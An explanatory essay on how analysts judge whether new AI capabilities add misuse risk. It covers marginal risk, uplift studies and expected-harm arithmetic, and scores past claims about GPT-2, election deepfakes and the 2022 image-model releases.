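# Judging which new AI capabilities add misuse risk: what past assessments got right and wrong

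## What it means to say that a capability adds little risk

Misuse of artificial intelligence means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It excludes accidents and systems that misbehave on their own. Since 2019, developers, academics and governments have repeatedly had to judge whether a new capability would help people do harm or only let them do what older tools already allowed. They have assessed machine-written text, generated images, cloned voices, models that write code, models that assist with biology, and open weights (the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it). In some cases they missed real dangers, and in others they warned of harm that did not happen.

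Most of the arguments are about marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines it as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. "Marginal" means "additional", as in economics, so a marginal risk can be enormous. The total risk can also be high when the marginal risk is low, since fraud may be rampant before a new tool arrives and just as rampant afterwards. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adopted the concept in a July 2024 report on open weights, and added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

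Any such comparison needs a baseline, the state of the world against which the assessor measures the new system. The baseline might be web search, photo-editing software or last year's models. The choice is contentious because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns, it can lead to accepting ever more dangerous models.

Uplift, a narrower idea than risk, is the measured improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, when that person has an AI system. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express it as the ratio of performance with the system to performance with ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the system didn't help, and 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people score zero without the system and above zero with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and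 colleagues treat as a sign that something has become newly possible for them.

How much a model appears to help depends heavily on which task the experimenters choose. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that the result is weak evidence. Neither experiment measured harm, which would require many further steps and a person who wanted to take them.

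### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) adapts threat modelling from computer security into a six-step procedure for judging marginal risk. The paper, written by 25 people from universities, companies and civil society, focuses on models with open weights, but the steps work for any new capability.

1. Identify the threat: the harm, the people who would attempt it, their resources and the way they would go about it. A lone scammer who writes deceptive emails to a firm's accountants is a different threat from a state that does the same.
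2. Describe the existing risk, as it stands without the new system.
3. Describe the existing defences, legal as well as technical. A spam filter screens an email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that already exists, whereas machine-made images of child abuse might overwhelm police forces that could cope with the earlier volume.
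5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, bearing in mind that the same models may help the defenders.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve, how far the cost of running them will fall and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different harm, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They did not call those studies flawed. An incomplete study may be sound in what it covers and still be unable, by itself, to show that open models had increased the danger. But a study that never established the existing risk also cannot show that the added risk is small, so the fact that nobody has demonstrated an added risk does not establish that it is low.

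The procedure can give different answers for different kinds of misuse. In the two cases they worked through, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people. They also noted that the method covers only harms somebody has thought of, and that it does not weigh benefits against risks, so it is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model.

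### Added risk as a sum

Arithmetic makes the comparison stricter. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards institute, treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large. Adding up that quantity over everyone who might attempt a harm, and over every way of attempting it, gives

**added risk = Σ (attempts × chance of success × harm) with the system − Σ (attempts × chance of success × harm) without it**

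Σ is the sum over every pairing of a type of actor with an attack path, which is the full sequence of steps from an intention to a completed harm. "Attempts" is the number of attempts per year. "Harm" is the average damage from a successful attempt, measured in a single unit such as money or lives. The sum has to cover all the paths because a criminal who switches from one kind of fraud to an easier one lowers one term and raises another.

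Recent work on risk estimation follows the same pattern. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the existing level of risk from the level expected once an assistant is released with its safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with estimates for a world without language models, drawn largely from historical frequencies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds a separate model for each combination of attacker, target and method, from simple phishing to state espionage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basic measure for the misuse limits that different companies set themselves.

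Some invented figures for a single kind of fraud show why the sum has to keep different people apart.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, without the model | 20 | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Experts, with the model | 20 | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Novices, without the model | 100 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Novices, with the model | 500 | 10% | $100,000 | $5,000,000 |

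The model does not help experts, so a trial that recruited only experts would show no uplift. But expected losses still rise from $1.1 million to $6 million, entirely because of novices. Their success rate rises tenfold and the number who try rises fivefold, so the expected losses they cause rise fiftyfold. A laboratory trial can measure the change in success rate but can hardly measure the change in how many people try, because the experimenters decide who attempts the task. A model can also add risk through experts, since saving them time can still lead them to make more attempts even if it doesn't improve their work.

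*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height. Each actor arrives with part of a ladder already built from skill, money, equipment and contacts, and AI can supply some of the missing rungs. It may supply none that an expert lacks, fill a novice's ladder halfway but still leave the gate out of reach, or provide the one rung that a well-equipped organisation was missing.

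Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, does this type of calculation with real populations in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). The scenario is a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic with help from a hypothetical future AI system that can coach people in laboratory work and planning. Righetti assumed the system would raise the share of people able to make a virus in a laboratory from about 20% to 40% among holders of doctorates in laboratory biology, and from 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. There are only about 150,000 of these doctorate holders, so the increase adds about 30,000 capable people. There are about 20 million of these bachelor's graduates, so the increase adds about 2 million. Righetti also assumed that the share who would try doubles among the bachelor's graduates and stays the same among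 the doctorate holders.

On these assumptions, the system raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti's 90% ranges for the yearly chance are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the system and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures are not measurements, but they are useful because a reader who disagrees with the result has to say which number is wrong.

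### Today's system and the next one

"This system adds little risk today" is a claim about one model, with the tools attached to it and the world as it stood at the time, and an assessor can test it. Testing that model can't establish that "systems of this kind will add little risk," which is a forecast about models nobody has built yet. People often confuse the two claims, partly because dropping a single word or date can turn the first into the second. Kapoor and colleagues limited their conclusions with the words "current" and "at present." NTIA made the distinction explicit, saying that research on released models provides a baseline but relatively little support for conclusions about future releases, and that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

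A forecast about a whole class of systems can still be reasonable, but it needs different support, namely reasons to think that the obstacle lies outside the model. For example, a model can write unlimited propaganda, but political influence also takes an audience, as CSIS points out. If an audience is what propagandists lack, a model that writes better will change little, this year or next. But a forecast based on the model making too many mistakes will hold only if models stop improving.

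Even the claim about today's system can become outdated while the system is still on the market, because users connect it to new tools, retrain it on their own data and find ways around its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore says that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow, and recommends new tests after any material change in training, tools or how the system is released.

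### Rules for scoring past judgments

NIST recommends that developers document how earlier risk predictions compare with the actual impact of similar models. Doing this for the public judgments since 2019 requires recording each one's original wording, who made it, the evidence available at the time, what happened afterwards (with dates, up to December 2026), and a verdict.

| Verdict | When it applies |
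|---|---|
| Held | Events bore out the claim for all the systems and the whole period that its wording covered |
| Held only for the system judged | The claim was true of the model assessed, but later models of the same kind, or the same model with new tools, added serious risk |
| Failed | The claim was that little risk would follow, and serious added misuse came from the systems and within the period it covered |
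| False alarm | Someone predicted serious misuse, and it did not come about in the form or time stated |
| Unresolved | The evidence cannot tell one outcome from another |

Whether an assessment was right depends on exactly what it claimed. An assessment that a particular model added little risk is not wrong because the model's successor added a great deal, though anyone who quoted it as reassurance about the successor was wrong. A warning tied to an event, such as an election, was a false alarm if the event passed without the predicted harm, but an undated warning is not a false alarm just because nothing has happened so far. It also matters who made the assessment, since a developer that judges its own product has a commercial interest in the answer.

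A small trial from the time that found "no significant difference" between people with and without a model may have been too small to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for equivalence tests, which check whether any effect lies within limits set beforehand. They also argue that in this field, missing a real danger does more harm than raising a false alarm. That is a sensible rule for designing a trial but a poor one for judging past assessments, because false alarms also do harm. They can delay research, prevent useful applications and make people less likely to heed the next warning.

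### Why misuse is hard to observe

Much misuse is never recorded. Victims of blackmail and fraud keep quiet, companies have reasons to do the same, and often nobody can tell whether the offender used AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that as of May 2026 only the European Union and California had AI-specific reporting duties, both narrow, with New York to follow in 2027. Public databases rely on news stories, which favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is no evidence of safety. That is too strong as a general rule, because a warning can't be tested if years without such misuse never count against it. A lack of reports is evidence about harms that everyone would notice, such as an epidemic,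 but almost no evidence about private ones.

Where records do exist, they seldom show what AI caused. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in a year. Some of those adversaries would have attacked anyway, so the figure does not measure added risk. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that criminals and states were certainly using AI in cyberattacks, but that its effect on the overall number and severity of attacks remained uncertain.

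Precautions make it harder to tell whether a risk judgment was right. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or there may have been nothing to prevent. The fair verdict is then "unresolved", unless the same capability soon became available elsewhere without the precaution, which comes close to testing what would have happened without it. Once an outcome is known, the evidence that pointed towards it also looks stronger than it did before, so the record should include the original wording and evidence. A judgment can be reasonable on that evidence and still turn out to be wrong.

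A claim that a capability adds little risk depends on total harm, so it can become false because attempts increase, even if each use is no more harmful than before. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the Stanford AI Index's counts of reported AI incidents of all kinds as 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls them severe underestimates. Reported incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, while over roughly the same period weekly ChatGPT users rose from 200 million to 700 million, by Bengio and colleagues' figures. Incidents therefore rose steeply in total but fell by more than half per ChatGPT user. Neither trend is a reliable measure of harm, because the counts also change with press attention. To find out whether the systems themselves have become more dangerous, Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately, and they decline to give an estimate where the plausible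 range for either spans more than a factor of 100.

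## Machine-written text and political fakes: GPT-2 and the election warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening in the same style for a page or more. But OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

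OpenAI could still imagine people using such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It thought the technology was making disinformation campaigns cheaper, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. Its staff admitted that they weren't sure this was the right decision and that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but they hoped to give other people time to discuss the consequences.

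In May 2019, OpenAI followed its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model with what it called a staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and looks for misuse after each one.

| 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave for releasing this size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Gave researchers something to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train one like it |
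| August | 774 million | No malicious use found, and several useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | Barely more convincing to readers than the August model, and no strong evidence of misuse |

### What the partner studies measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. They had the model continue a real New York Times article from its first paragraph or two, then selected the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the machine-written articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was about 75%, which was not statistically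 different from the figure for the real newspaper.

Hand-picking outputs makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which software chose the stories, removing only obvious junk. Readers rated the credibility of the three models' stories at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from the smallest model to the largest. Many noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

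The credibility score rose only from 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model to 6.91 for the full model, and OpenAI counted this small increase as a reason to release the full model. That was a sound comparison with what anyone could already download, but the smaller model was available because OpenAI itself had released it in August. A credible article also doesn't necessarily cause harm. The Cornell studies tested whether people believed an article that a researcher showed them, not whether they would have come across it on their own, shared it or voted differently because of it.

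Researchers at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI's simplest detector was right 88% of the time about text from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% about text from the largest, in a test where guessing would score 50%. A better detector reached about 95%, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% or more. Less accurate detectors raise too many false alarms when machine-written posts are rare. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will catch 9,500 of the machine-written ones but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags will be human-written.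 Detectors were more useful against whole networks of accounts. The Middlebury researchers found that a detector that missed most synthetic propaganda almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be grounds for suspicion.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. It added that misuse would become more likely if the output of such models became more reliable and coherent. Solaiman and colleagues expected misuse to require less skill and money over time, and thought that somebody would eventually build an easy public interface that let unskilled people generate text on a large scale. They called this a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive.

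### What nine months of watching could reveal

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers: amateurs with few resources, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They mainly monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who showed little technical understanding, and it had declined by mid-May. They attributed this talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have caused much of the interest that its monitoring detected.

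Solaiman and colleagues had little evidence about the top tier. They wrote that state operations are notoriously hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Anyone who downloads a model can run it privately, and OpenAI had no record of what those users typed. The middle tier would have needed time, because fitting a text generator into a real spam or propaganda operation was, by Solaiman and colleagues' account, slow work. Yet the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only about three months when OpenAI released the full one. The staged release could therefore have caught abuse that was quick, clumsy and public, and OpenAI found none. That lowered OpenAI's estimate of the threat from amateurs, but it was very weak evidence about anyone patient or competent.

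Researchers disagreed at the time about whether withholding the full GPT-2 model was sensible or a stunt. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in the same magazine, argued the opposite. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, with many thinking that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted headlines. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hype and of spreading fear, and Mark Riedl said that withholding a model inflates its reputation while preventing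 anyone from checking the work.

By August the argument had turned to whether the staged release was useful in practice. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group to which OpenAI belonged, who called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that withholding the model hindered research on countermeasures more than it hindered copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging did little good for work so easy to replicate but might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release on similar grounds, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

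Later events can't settle what OpenAI's motives were, and a precaution can be both sincere and good publicity. The delay probably prevented very little harm. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Cohen and a colleague published their replication in August. A similar model was therefore available without the precaution, and no wave of fake news followed. The delay also had few drawbacks, and researchers produced the credibility and detection studies during those nine months.

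### The forecast that fakes would swing elections

Others had already predicted that synthetic video, audio and text would distort elections. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in 2018 that a damaging fake, released too close to a vote to be debunked, could tip the result. Similar warnings came before the 2020 US election and again in 2023, when several news outlets reported fears that LLaMA, a language model Meta had released with open weights, would cause a surge of misinformation. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and wrote that AI was amplifying information that "could destabilize societies." The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that 2024 was supposed to be the first AI election, with experts predicting a flood of deepfakes (AI-made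 or AI-altered recordings and images of real people) and fabricated evidence of fraud.

At least one person who had given such warnings changed his mind before most of the 2024 elections. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, had criticised "AI minimizers" in late 2023. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* reports that by April 2024 he was comparing what AI adds to misinformation with what a snowball adds to the ocean.

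Sayash Kapoor, lead author of the six-step procedure for judging marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, tested the forecast against the 2024 record in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took all 78 cases in a worldwide database kept by the magazine *WIRED* and asked what each one was for. In 39 they found no intent to deceive. Most of the campaign uses were attempts to improve a candidate's material, for example by translating a speech, and in Venezuela journalists had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. (Four cases were financial scams, so the non-deceptive share of purely political uses was 39 out of 74.)

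For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using an actor, a voice impersonator or someone good at Photoshop. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, all 39 would have cost less than $12,000, which any serious campaign or intelligence service could afford. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found that cruder "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speech and misleading cuts, were seven times as common as AI content in known misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common.

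The most famous AI fake of 2024 was a recorded call that voters received before the New Hampshire primary in January, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A human impersonator would have done as well. PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. It also quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who noted that AI did not drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

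Meta stated in December 2024 that, during the major elections that year, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated.

These counts all depend on what journalists and fact-checkers can recognise, and a fake video of a president is much easier to recognise than a thousand machine-written comments from invented people. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may be missing many entries. They had also predicted in 2023 that there would be no misinformation apocalypse, so they were partly assessing their own prediction. The counts are good evidence that no visible fake decided a national election in 2024, but much weaker evidence about machine-written text, which was OpenAI's original concern.

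### Why more false content did not mean more influence

Before the 2024 elections, Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued that generative AI would have little effect. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they considered fears that it would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, and judged all three overblown. According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they argued that polish can make propaganda look less authentic, that AI does little to improve the systems that deliver tailored messages to chosen people, and that most recipients ignore those messages.

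Kapoor and Narayanan consider the quantity of false information in terms of supply and demand. People look for information that agrees with what they already believe, and there was plenty of false information of every kind before 2019. A propagandist who produces ten times as much is still competing for the same people's limited attention, and those people are mostly partisans who need no persuading. They will accept even a crude fake if they want to believe it, while people who don't want to believe it will rarely be persuaded by a perfect one. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, and adds that people often share political content to signal which side they are on, in which case they may not care whether it is genuine.

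The other half of the argument is about distribution. A false story has no effect until people see it, and that takes followers, advertising money, a network of fake accounts that platforms keep deleting, or a famous person willing to repeat it. AI made writing the story take almost no effort, but most of these are as hard to get as before. The Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, by someone who had worked on election safety at large technology companies, reaches the same conclusion and puts more of the blame on platforms that never fixed their older weaknesses.

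*Generative Propaganda* (2025) accepts that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than expected but disputes the explanation. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate instead of smearing one, because a hidden smear could land them in court or ruin their reputation. In this view, fear of the consequences and the social setting restrain them more than cost, quality or distribution does. If so, the restraint would weaken wherever the law became lax or voters stopped minding. The study also describes hostile uses that involve no deceptive images of people, which an audit of deepfakes would miss. Deepfakes may also have influence that doesn't show up in votes in the short run. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that they did seem to stir up hostility between parties and entrench misleading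 impressions of candidates.

The persuasion experiments of 2025 are a more serious challenge. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Further training made the models as much as 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have expected. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues report that before the 2024 US election, a conversation with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement.

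So models can change the minds of people on the other side, which was close to hopeless according to the demand argument. But the experimenters got people's attention by paying them to talk politics with a machine for several minutes, whereas a campaign that posts a chatbot online has to find volunteers. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots by choice, however, and a company or government that controls a popular one already has their attention. Scarce attention therefore limits outsiders who want to reach those people, but not whoever runs the service.

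### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test because campaigns had by then begun using AI in earnest. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle and that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000. Spending on all political advertising for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so if the two counts cover the same media, AI-made advertisements accounted for less than 3% of spending.

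Some AI-made political advertisements were deceptive. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) documents a conservative nonprofit group's AI-generated advertisements, which distorted the words and positions of the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure of AI use.

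Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. Democrats took both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had suggested. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports Republican strategists saying that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The result rules out the idea that AI advertising could win an election by itself, but a small effect remains possible, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the ads, and groups tend to aim their attacks at candidates who are already doing well. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, written after a meeting of researchers at Georgetown University, still list the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

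False claims about the vote itself were plentiful, and the way they spread and faded fits the demand argument well. *After the Vote*, a review by the social media monitoring group Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts citing reports of power cuts and faulty machines at polling places as proof of fraud. The rumours mostly faded after President Donald Trump told the *New York Times* that he was willing to accept the results. He later shared posts that cast doubt on the count, but these did not spread widely.

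An influence operation exposed shortly before the vote fits the argument less well. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill, who said the copy read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Good writing did win distribution in this case, because editors controlled access to readers and judged contributors largely by their prose. GPT-2, which sometimes described fires burning under water, would have struggled to get past them. It is not known how many readers saw the stories or whether any believed them.

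The case also shows how weak monitoring was in 2019. OpenAI could catch these operatives because they were using its own service, where it can look for suspicious accounts. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI could not have seen what they were doing, just as it could not see how people used GPT-2.

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| People might use the full GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam at scale (February 2019) | False alarm | No such campaign came to light, even after others published similar models |
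| There is no strong evidence that anyone has misused GPT-2 (November 2019) | Held | True as worded, though skilled groups could have escaped notice |
| Misuse will become more likely as output becomes more reliable (November 2019) | Held | By 2026 state operatives were placing machine-written news in real outlets |
| AI fakes will swing the US elections of 2020 and 2024 | False alarm | Audits found few deceptive fakes in 2024 and no sign that they decided the result |
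| AI disinformation could be among the biggest threats to the 2026 midterms | False alarm, on early evidence | Heavy use of AI advertising, no sign that it swayed the outcome |
| Fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown (2023) | Held for elections up to 2026 | The predicted flood did not change results |
| Better technology will not make AI disinformation more effective (2024) | Unresolved | Conversation with a chatbot persuades people in experiments, and nobody has measured it in a real campaign |

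The first verdict holds even though OpenAI's warning had no date, because the warning concerned a particular model, and far better ones have been free to download for years. Nobody has a reason to build a propaganda campaign on GPT-2 now, so the warning can no longer come true. OpenAI was right about where language models were heading, but wrong to apply that point to GPT-2, which was still too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist. The World Economic Forum's claim can't be scored in the same way, because it ranked all misinformation, only part of which involves AI, against other global risks.

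As the earlier worry has faded, concern has grown that voters will stop believing genuine evidence. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts had this concern before the midterms. Kapoor and Narayanan, though sceptical about the danger of fakes, accept that politicians can dismiss real but embarrassing recordings as AI-made. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. It requires only that the public know convincing fakes are possible, so warnings about deepfakes may add to it. The Daily Beast cites emerging research suggesting that alarm about deepfakes weakens people's faith in election results. The 2024 audits could not measure disbelief in genuine recordings, because they counted only fakes.

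## Image generation: the argument that photo editing already existed

People faked photographs long before they had computers. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* compares modern worries about video with the history of the *New York Evening Graphic*, which was notorious in the 1920s and 1930s for running composite pictures as if they were genuine. Adobe Photoshop later let anyone with a desktop computer and some patience make such fakes. So when programs that turn a written description into a picture reached the public in 2022, it was easy to argue that they added little risk, because skilled people could already fake whatever they liked.

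PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* (2024) distinguishes two forms of this argument. Some people argue that Photoshop caused the same alarm more than 30 years ago and society hasn't collapsed, so the alarm about AI deserves less attention. Others point out only that fake photographs are nothing new, which is true but doesn't tell us how many fakes there will be, who will make them or whom they will show.

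Around the 2022 releases of image models, the comparison with photo editing came up mostly in online debate. Sceptics asked the models' critics for evidence that the new tools made sexual fakes of a chosen person easier to produce or more convincing than photo-editing software did. It was a fair question, and the first results were often too rough to fool anybody.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of the London start-up Stability AI, made a related case when he released its image model that August. He told Parmy Olson, a columnist whose piece ran in the Taipei Times (2022), that a rise in fake images was coming anyway and that people would learn not to be bothered by them. He was comparing his model with what somebody else would soon have released, whereas the Photoshop argument compares new models with tools that already existed. Olson agreed that somebody else would have released a similar model,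 but she also saw a weakness in the Photoshop comparison. Photoshop might still produce a better fake of a politician, but it took far more skill to use than Stability AI's free tool.

### Two companies, two releases

OpenAI gave a small group of trusted users access to its image model, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company had filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company also used technical measures to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people, screened requests and uploaded pictures, and admitted more users only as it gained confidence in these precautions. The model stayed on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could monitor requests and close accounts.

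Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than 3 million images by mid-May. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or fewer than 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. This rate is very low, but OpenAI had hand-picked the users and asked them not to share realistic faces, and the figure counts only images its systems flagged.

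Much of OpenAI's concern was about deception. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* gives this as the reason for rejecting uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. In *Ask an AI Art Generator for Any Image*, Stern (2022) found that DALL-E 2 refused a request that named Elon Musk but accepted one that named Stern. A filter on famous names did not protect private individuals, such as a schoolgirl or a colleague, who had to rely on OpenAI's other precautions.

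Stability AI released its image model, Stable Diffusion, on August 22, 2022, for anyone to download and run on their own computer. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the model's licence as focused on "the ethical and legal use of the model as your responsibility." The release also included a safety classifier, a program that screens finished pictures, but its stated purpose was to remove images "that may not be desired by the model user." Users could adjust the classifier, while the people depicted in the images had no say in what it removed.

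In The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022), Mostaque defended openness by calling it condescending not to trust society with the technology, though he granted that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird." He predicted that "as billions use this tech harms will be negated." A company spokesperson told Stern that the US Constitution protects the right to parody public figures. Stability AI (2023) told Congress the following May that it released its models openly "to promote access for all."

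Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2022) reported that by November Stability AI had changed course and restricted both sexual images and pictures of celebrities in version 2. Mostaque explained that a model able to produce both images of children and sexual images was likely to lead to disaster. Some users accused the company of censorship. Anyone who wanted the earlier version could keep using it.

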